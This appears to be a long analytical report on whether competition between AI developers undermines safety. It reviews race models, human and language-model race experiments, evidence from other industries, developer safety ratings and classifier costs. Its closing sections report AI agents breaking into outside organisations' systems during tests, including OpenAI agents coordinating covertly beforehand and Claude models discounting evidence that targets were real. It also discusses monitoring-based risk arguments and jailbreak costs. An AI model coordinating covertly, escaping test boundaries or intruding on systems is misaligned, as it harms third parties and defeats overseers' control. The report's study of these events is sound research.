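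If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, safety falls by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5 and rises by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical competitors safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Anyone who wants to tax or restrict compute to improve safety needs evidence that the danger grows faster than safety research can offset it.

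If one developer receives a large enough compute subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can afford enough safety work to make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by paying for more performance while the race is still close.

Jensen and colleagues also compare developers that differ in caution, calling a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely.

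The large subsidy works by giving one developer a lead that nobody can challenge, which no frontier developer has today. Unlike money from investors, the subsidy also lowers the price of compute. The model shows that very cheap compute could make a cautious developer safer, but not that borrowing to buy expensive compute would do the same.

### What the models leave out

Gan leaves out the revenue from serving customers, and none of these models includes debts or investors' targets. One way to account for financing is to raise the discount rate, which Gan sets at 3 per cent a year. Anthropic would pay Broadcom 9 per cent on its notes. With a 9 per cent discount rate, the hurdle under a common rule would triple from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent a month. For three racing developers, it would rise from 8.3 to about 9.8 per cent, so competition for the prize would still be the main reason to hurry.

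Gan's model has a bigger gap in its treatment of safety research. It assumes that a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 per cent, however capable the AI models being studied are. Anthropic's reason for building frontier models was that some dangers can be studied only in strong ones. If that is right, a year spent with weaker models would teach researchers less, and delay would be less valuable. If researchers learned nothing, slower development in Gan's model would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

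Most of the developers in these models seek profit and differ little from each other. They can't discover a danger and warn the others, share a safety method or persuade a government to act, which are the main things Anthropic and OpenAI said a place at the frontier would let them do. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to the rest of society. Experiments can test whether people compete as selfishly as the developers in these models.

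A sole developer isn't necessarily careful either. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist releases a model at the right time for society only if its share of the possible harm equals its share of the benefit. If the public gains $3 for every $1 of profit, the monopolist receives a quarter of the benefit and should have to pay a quarter of any damage. If it would pay only a tenth, it has reason to release too early.

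None of the models includes the harm a sole developer could do by abusing its power, so they may all make a monopoly look better than it is. Suppose someone considers a dictatorship as bad as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In Gan's 25 per cent scenario, merging three developers into one would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, so the merger would be worthwhile to that person only if it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than that.

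A common rule would give the same reduction as a merger, because the hurdle in Gan's formula is r both under a common rule and when N equals 1. Each company would still gain by secretly breaking the rule, so the case for a merger depends on whether such cheating would be harder to prevent than a monopoly's abuse of power.

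## Experiments and other industries on competition and safety

People may be more careful or more reckless than the developers in race models. Researchers can test this by paying people to race each other in experiments, or by studying industries where competition changed and someone recorded what happened to quality or safety.

### People in a two-company race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and had each represent a company racing for "technological supremacy". The rules were:

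1. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development before seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company one step forward, and unsafe development moves it one and a half.
2. Each round pays a small sum. Two safe players earn 1 unit each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
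4. The company that has moved furthest wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied players get 50 units each.
5. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The maximum was the only rule that differed between groups.

The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in units, if the race lasts nine rounds.

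| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

At the two higher maximums, both players do much better if both stay safe, but either can nearly double its expected earnings by playing unsafe once while the other stays safe. At the lowest maximum, playing unsafe throughout doesn't leave the pair worse off.

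Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their taste for risk did not predict how often they did so. The first prediction may have failed partly because, as the table shows, a single unsafe move is worth almost as much at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60.

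The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members played unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploring the data afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In some statistical models, someone with a 50 per cent chance of playing unsafe after a safe move by the rival would have a 65 to 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. In the model that the researchers had registered in advance, the figure is only 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.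 That model may understate copying because it gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, and two players who copy each other will end up with similar levels.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player one step ahead had about a 43 per cent chance of choosing unsafe, against 50 per cent for a player who was level. But when the player had just chosen unsafe, leaders were estimated to take slightly more risk. Whether the first result is statistically significant also depends on which other variables the model includes.

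Part of the difficulty is that a player's position depends on their earlier moves. Both players play the same number of rounds, and only unsafe moves earn the extra half-step, so the leader is always the player who has chosen unsafe more often. People who prefer unsafe moves therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a tendency for leaders to relax. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the preference for unsafe moves.

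The same rule guarantees that winners played unsafe more often than losers. The 16-percentage-point difference reflects only how unevenly the pairs behaved. The result still illustrates the problem for a cautious developer, which in this game can win only against an even more cautious rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the risk-taking of trailing players as fear of falling behind, but the payoffs could explain it without fear. An unsafe move always earns 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, and losers never suffer setbacks, so a player who expects to lose can take the extra money without risk.

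Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. It also left out harm to anyone but the players. A developer whose model injures strangers might bear less of the harm than these players did, which would make caution even harder to sustain. But a company also has a reputation to protect, staff who may object, and far more than £2 at stake.

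### Language models in the same race

In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game against copies of themselves. The team included both researchers from the first experiment. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

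Models with similar averages could follow different rules. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. A simulation of the game in which successful strategies spread predicts the same behaviour at those two levels. When the team sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, human games appeared in all of them and Claude Opus 5's in only two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the companies was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano.

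The team also extended the race to three, four and five companies, with two small OpenAI models as players:

| Model | Unsafe with three companies | With four | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model took steadily more risk as rivals joined, but the payments also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of companies. Two companies that both play safe earn 1 unit each per round, while five that all play safe lose 0.2 units each.

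It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When the team replaced the words with letter codes, its choices also depended on which letter stood for "safe".

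Instructions affected the tested models' behavior more than the race did. Models played unsafely 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive loved risk than when told that the executive avoided it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how people would run an AI company. They may be more relevant to companies that delegate decisions to AI agents, whose caution would depend heavily on how their instructions were worded.

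### Where competition lowered quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to test whether scientists do worse work when they fear someone else will publish first.

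They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts that scientists knew before starting work on it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, an increase of 60 per cent. Teams finished these structures more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size moves an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

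Three checks by Hill and Stein make it likely that competition caused much of the decline in quality, rather than promising proteins simply being harder to work on. First, controlling for complexity made little difference. Second, the decline was smaller among government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups published only about 20 per cent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. Third, in a survey experiment covering several fields, scientists led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

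Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. That implies 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. A wider range of cost assumptions gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Of the industries here, structural biology is the most like a race to release a new AI model. Coming second isn't ruinous in either field. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. A moderate reward for being first can therefore be enough to make people rush. The big difference is that the harm from a dangerous AI model may be irreversible, whereas another team can replace a poor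 protein structure.

Competition among vehicle testers led to lawbreaking. New York State licenses private garages to check car emissions, and a garage that passes a dirty car can win years of repair work from a grateful owner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, raised pass rates, though by less than the one before.

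Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that differences between the cars explain the pattern. Garages became more lenient only when others nearby could take their customers, and those with loyal customers responded less to competition. New garages were the most lenient. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail.

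The closest counterpart to these garages in AI is an auditor that a developer chooses and pays. If several auditors competed for developers' business, the lenient ones might win it. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where credit ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. AI developers themselves are less like the garages, but the comparison holds wherever customers want something that puts others at risk, such as a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests.

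### Where safety held up

American nuclear power gives the opposite result. From the late 1990s, electric utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Utilities with regulated prices kept the rest. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with those at the rest, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. She found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary of the study, she reports declines in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the sold reactors' electricity output also rose by about 10 percentage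 points.

Her explanation is that unsafe reactors are unprofitable. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour, its owner loses $960,000 in sales each day that a fault or a regulator keeps it shut. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to worry about these losses.

The improvement itself is in doubt. After correcting what it describes as problems with data and methods in this research, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. The evidence doesn't suggest that the sales made reactors less safe, but it doesn't firmly establish that reactors became safer because of them.

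The sales also brought many reactors under fewer, more specialised owners, so better management by large operators, rather than competition, may explain some of the gains. If so, concentration was part of what improved safety. The study can't measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, which matters most, so using it to judge that risk means assuming that plants with fewer minor incidents are less likely to have one. A similar assumption about AI would be risky, because a model that makes few everyday mistakes might still help someone build a weapon.

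Many people also expected competition to make airlines less safe. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, counted an average of 3.8 fatal airline accidents a year after the United States deregulated fares and routes, down from 6.3 before. The decline makes a large increase in danger unlikely, but it doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same period.

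Financial pressure may matter more than competition itself. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's profit margin in one year with its accidents in the next, allowing for the number and length of its flights, its experience and conditions such as flying in Alaska. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, near misses and other hazardous incidents. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines.

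Accidents are so rare that this kind of evidence is fragile. The average airline in the sample had 1.35 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Earlier studies with less data had found little connection between profits and accidents. Incidents are more common, but a careful airline may report more of them. Bad management might also cause both financial losses and accidents.

Rose doesn't treat her result as an argument for or against deregulation. It gives some support to the case for large capital, since a company short of money may put off maintenance or training. But she measured profits, which don't show whether an AI developer has enough cash to pay for compute during a delay.

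### Why the industries differ

| Setting | Result | Who bears the harm | Can buyers judge quality? | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural biology | Competition made work faster and worse | Later researchers | Yes, from published scores | No safety regulator |
| Vehicle testing | Competition increased illegal passes | The public | Yes, but they want leniency | Rules that garages can evade |
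| Nuclear power | No sign that market pricing reduced safety | The owner, and the public in a serious accident | No | A regulator can shut a plant |
| Airlines | Lower profits went with more accidents | Passengers, crew and the airline | Only in part | A regulator inspects airlines |

Four settings are too few to show which of these differences matters most, but the vehicle study includes a comparison within one industry. Cars built before 1996 had to take a tailpipe test, which mechanics can fake by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. From 2004, New York tested newer cars by reading the fault codes stored in their onboard computers. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate.

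That is discouraging for AI, because developers can train their models to do well on known tests. A safety standard based on published questions would resemble the tailpipe test, while unannounced tests by outsiders with access to the model would be closer to the onboard computer.

A regulator also needs capable inspectors. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that the American nuclear regulator tends to send its less experienced inspectors to the plants farthest from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the emergency training scores of the plant's staff by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but the industry already has strict rules, and the paper estimates that the improvement is worth $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses.

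Who bears the harm helps explain why reactor owners and garages behaved so differently. A reactor owner loses sales through many of its own mistakes, whereas a garage that passes a dirty car leaves the pollution to everyone else. Hausman warns that even reactor owners have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. She thinks her result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. An AI developer is more like the garage when its failures would harm people who are not its customers.

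Making a company bear its own losses may still not be enough. In the race experiment, players bore all of the risk they took, yet they played unsafely more than half the time. The prize for winning was so large compared with the other payments that many accepted the risk. Liability would restrain an AI developer only if the expected damages were large compared with the value of being first.

Informed buyers are a less reliable safeguard than they seem. Car owners knew exactly what lenient garages offered and gave them their business. Other biologists could see the quality scores of hurried structures, but the credit for being first still made rushing worthwhile. Airline passengers suffer when safety is poor, but they can rarely observe maintenance or training.

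In the vehicle study, leniency increased well before the market became crowded, so most of the pressure to cut corners could already exist among the handful of companies that build frontier models. In that case, closing a few small followers would do little to relieve it.

New garages, however, were the most lenient, and profits mattered most for safety at smaller airlines. A cautious AI developer would face similar pressure in its first years, before it had loyal customers or steady income. Patient investors could help it survive losses, but they couldn't stop customers from leaving for a rival with a more capable or less restricted model.

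## Comparing developers on money, capability and caution

Structural biologists and reactor owners offer only indirect evidence about AI companies. The developers' own records show more directly whether any of them lost a place at the frontier by being cautious, as long as caution is measured by more than what companies say about themselves.

### Ways to measure caution

The broadest outside rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across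 domains, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

Anthropic came first with a C+. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company got more than a D+.

The experts had to rely mostly on what companies chose to reveal, and the institute admits that it can't verify their claims. Two of its 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate or agree with it: whether a company answered the questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. These problems probably don't explain the order of the leading companies. When the two domains that reward openness most directly, governance and information sharing, are left out, Anthropic still ranks first on the letter grades, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, though Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks to less than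 0.3 points.

Most large developers also publish a safety framework, which describes what they will do if their models become dangerous in specified ways. A company can fully implement a weak framework. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, while Anthropic said it had implemented most of its own, but the experts gave Anthropic's framework a B- and Google's a C. They found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

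The share of staff or compute that a developer devotes to safety would be a better measure of what it gives up for safety, but developers rarely publish it. When the institute asked how many technical staff worked on safety, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Pledges are a poor substitute because developers may not keep them. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Even accurate figures would be hard to compare, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and sales.

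Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. The experts had given Google the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers that are equally good at looking for dangers are evidently not always equally good at protecting against them.

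Release dates are a poor guide to a developer's caution, because a late release may reflect a government request. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to new models in the summer of 2026.

### Six developers side by side

The table combines the institute's safety ratings with Epoch AI's compute estimates and positions on Epoch AI's capability index. Z.ai represents the Chinese developers because it has the highest safety rating among them.

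| Developer | Safety rating, July 2026 | Capability rank among the six | Compute for frontier AI at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 1 | At least 1 million |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2–3 | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2–3 | Perhaps just under 2 million |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 4–6 | Perhaps 1 million |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 4–6 | Unknown, but its R&D compute cost $216 million in the year to June 2025 |
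| xAI | F (0.65) | 4–6 | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Anthropic ranks first because Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November. The bottom three share a rank because the models they released in the summer were each about seven months behind and scored within 2.5 points of each other. The columns use data from different dates, so the table is only a rough comparison.

The three developers with the best safety ratings also have the strongest models. If the ratings were random, this would happen one time in 20. This overlap is evidence against the idea that cautious developers always fall behind, but caution may not have helped them. Developers with large revenues can pay for safety teams, outside testers and long reports. They also have more reason to test for dangerous abilities, since their models develop these abilities first. New laws in Europe and several American states also press them to publish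 safety frameworks.

The institute didn't rate Moonshot, which was closer to the frontier in the summer of 2026 than Meta, xAI or Z.ai. The comparison therefore leaves out the trailing developer that a cautious leader has most reason to watch.

Ratings have not risen with spending. Between the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D- and xAI from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. Seven months is a short period, and a change of one grade may reflect a new reviewer on the panel or the two indicators the institute added.

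### How Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

At the end of 2025 Anthropic appeared to be well funded but second to OpenAI. For two years it had spent less than half as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $9 billion, while OpenAI's chief financial officer put OpenAI's above $20 billion.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's figure reached $30 billion three months later, mainly because of demand for models that write code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI was growing too, but the gap had largely disappeared. The money also let Anthropic catch up in compute. Its first deal with SpaceX could cost more each year than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this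 spending grows fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic reached the frontier with less compute than OpenAI, its main rival, and most of its money came after its commercial success. That complicates the case for raising large sums first. Anthropic still needed billions of dollars to build a competitive model, but between 2024 and early 2026 it used its resources more productively than OpenAI did. In May 2026, Epoch estimated Anthropic's revenue per employee at about $14 million, compared with $6.5 million at OpenAI.

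Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz puts revenue 45 per cent above the previous quarter's, which implies that it had grown about two and a half times in the quarter before that. He suggests four causes:

- Customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5.
- OpenAI's competing model, GPT-6 Astra, was impressive.
- Anthropic's Fable models had problems over the retention of customers' data.
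- Business customers may use less AI in the summer.

Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed. Only the third could be a result of caution, and only if Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse. The first two suggest that a few disappointing models can quickly reduce a leading developer's sales, whatever its safety record. Growth did slow, but 45 per cent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

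### Money without a lead

xAI is the natural counterexample to Anthropic, because it has spent heavily on compute and has little to show for its lack of caution. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Far more compute than Z.ai's has not put it ahead of Z.ai, and it now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A developer that couldn't put its existing chips to better use was probably short of something else, such as staff, good research decisions or customers.

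Meta also trails the leaders, even though in 2025 it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them compute to match any competitor's. The two companies show that a developer can give up very little for safety and still fail to lead. But either might have fallen further behind if it had spent more on safety, so their cases don't show that caution has no effect on a developer's position.

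Safe Superintelligence tries to avoid commercial pressure by building a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. Ilya Sutskever, who had asked for thousands of extra chips at OpenAI in 2017, co-founded the company in June 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever argued that the gap between his company and its rivals was smaller than their fundraising suggested, because they use much of their compute to serve customers.

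He is right that total spending exaggerates the gap, but the gap in R&D compute alone is still large. Three billion dollars would have paid for about seven months of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, or four months at the rate projected for 2025. The company needs either much cheaper methods or investors who will keep funding it without sales. Because it has no product, outsiders can't place it on a capability index or test its safeguards. Investors have shown that they will fund a developer with this plan, but it isn't yet known whether the plan works.

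### What safeguards cost

Anthropic has published direct measurements for one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test against 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's safety training. With the classifiers, the share that succeeded fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Serving customers took 23.7 per cent more compute, and Claude refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

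A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cut the extra compute to about 1 per cent by running a lightweight check on every conversation and a more compute-intensive one only on those the first flagged. The system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in ordinary traffic, or one in 2,000. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, the first version would add about $2.4 billion and the second about $100 million.

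The cost of caution can therefore fall quickly when a developer does research on it. FAR.AI's results suggest that competitors can afford it too. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use in their products. Cost is thus a weak excuse for a company with Google's resources.

These figures cover only the cheapest kind of caution. The average refusal rate understates how often a filter refuses biologists, whose legitimate questions are the most likely to resemble dangerous ones. A filter also doesn't stop a model from pursuing its own goals inside the company. Dealing with that may require more testing, fewer uses of the model or a decision not to train it, and no developer has published what those options cost.

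Anthropic has also turned down business. It objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei lists other costly choices, including strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Nobody has reliably estimated the value of the lost sales.

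### How much time a lead buys

The developer in front can use its lead to work on safety until a rival catches up. Suppose it is L months ahead and stops improving its models, while the rival continues at a fraction f of its normal speed. The rival catches up after L / f months.

| Leader's advantage | Rival keeps its normal speed | Rival slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, an illustrative gap between leading American companies | 2 months | 4 months |
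| 4 months, as over Kimi K3 in July 2026 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7 months, as over Meta, xAI and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 | 7 months | 14 months |

The leader could instead keep training while moving part of its compute to safety research. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, or about 59 per cent every four months. If a four-month lead came entirely from having more compute, the leader could give 37 per cent of it to safety and still have as much left for capability research as its rival has. Giving 20 per cent would shorten the lead by just under two months, and the lead would not shrink further as long as both developers' compute kept growing at the same rate.

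This is probably the best numerical argument for a well-funded cautious developer. Total compute is growing so fast that a developer can devote a large share of it to safety and lose surprisingly little time. However, the calculation assumes that extra compute is useful for safety research and that both projects have equally good staff. If the best researchers also moved to safety, the leader might lose more time than calculated.

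Followers that copy would also slow down if the leader released nothing stronger, because they would soon run out of new material. The effect would be small at first, since a follower four months behind still has four months of published progress to copy. It would grow as the follower approached the leader's level and had to start paying for its own failed experiments. During a pause, followers would therefore close most of the gap at close to normal speed, but they might take considerably longer to overtake the leader.

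That protection depends on every leader slowing down. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI didn't, Moonshot could copy OpenAI. A leader that slowed down alone would have something closer to the two months in the first row, because its nearest competitor does its own research and has little need to copy.

Money determines whether a developer can afford to delay. If a one-month delay only postponed Anthropic's growth by a month, it would reduce a quarter's revenue by about 12 per cent, or $2.0 billion, at the third quarter's growth rate. Anthropic's cash reserve could cover that loss many times over, but the greater danger is that customers would leave permanently.

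### Testing Anthropic's reputation

The argument for a cautious leader depends on Anthropic being one. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a developer at the frontier shows that safety is practical and others follow. The spread of safety frameworks offers some support for this. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

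Developers can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their promises conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments have replaced it.

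Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that he thought were hard to reconcile with its mission. They include $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker pause policy and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws. Amodei replied that the compute and research were ordinary business, that the policy changes gave Anthropic the flexibility it needed and that it could have handled some other items better. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has made expensive sacrifices, but thinks circumstances forced its decision in several cases.

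The two lists conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic pays for filters, gives up some customers and publishes more than its rivals, while building the most capable models as fast as it can. Whether that counts as caution depends on whether the main danger is careless use of models or how fast they improve.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, the safeguard it is best known for, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company. But the lapse lasted almost a year at the company with the industry's highest safety rating.

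The same document sets out why Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In simplified form, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that:

1. The models probably can't do much harm without somebody noticing.
2. The bad behaviour that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause great harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
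4. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and other safeguards would have a reasonable chance of preventing it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

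If the risk is low because models have weak abilities, each stronger model removes some of that protection. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A developer that plans to stay at the frontier therefore can't argue for long that its models are low-risk because they are weak.

METR's review was light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A company that lets critics publish such a verdict is more open than one that never asks for a review.

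METR had much better access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason fits both caution and commercial secrecy, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

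Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which it treats automated research as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic had revised the threshold since its previous report. Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

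### The incidents of 2026

In early 2026, all the leading American developers except xAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Within months, a model from each of those four developers broke into another organisation's systems during a test.

The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and worked together beforehand. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

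Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between late July and early September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents resulted mainly from that mistake and were not a sign of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that position. Its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real.

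Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

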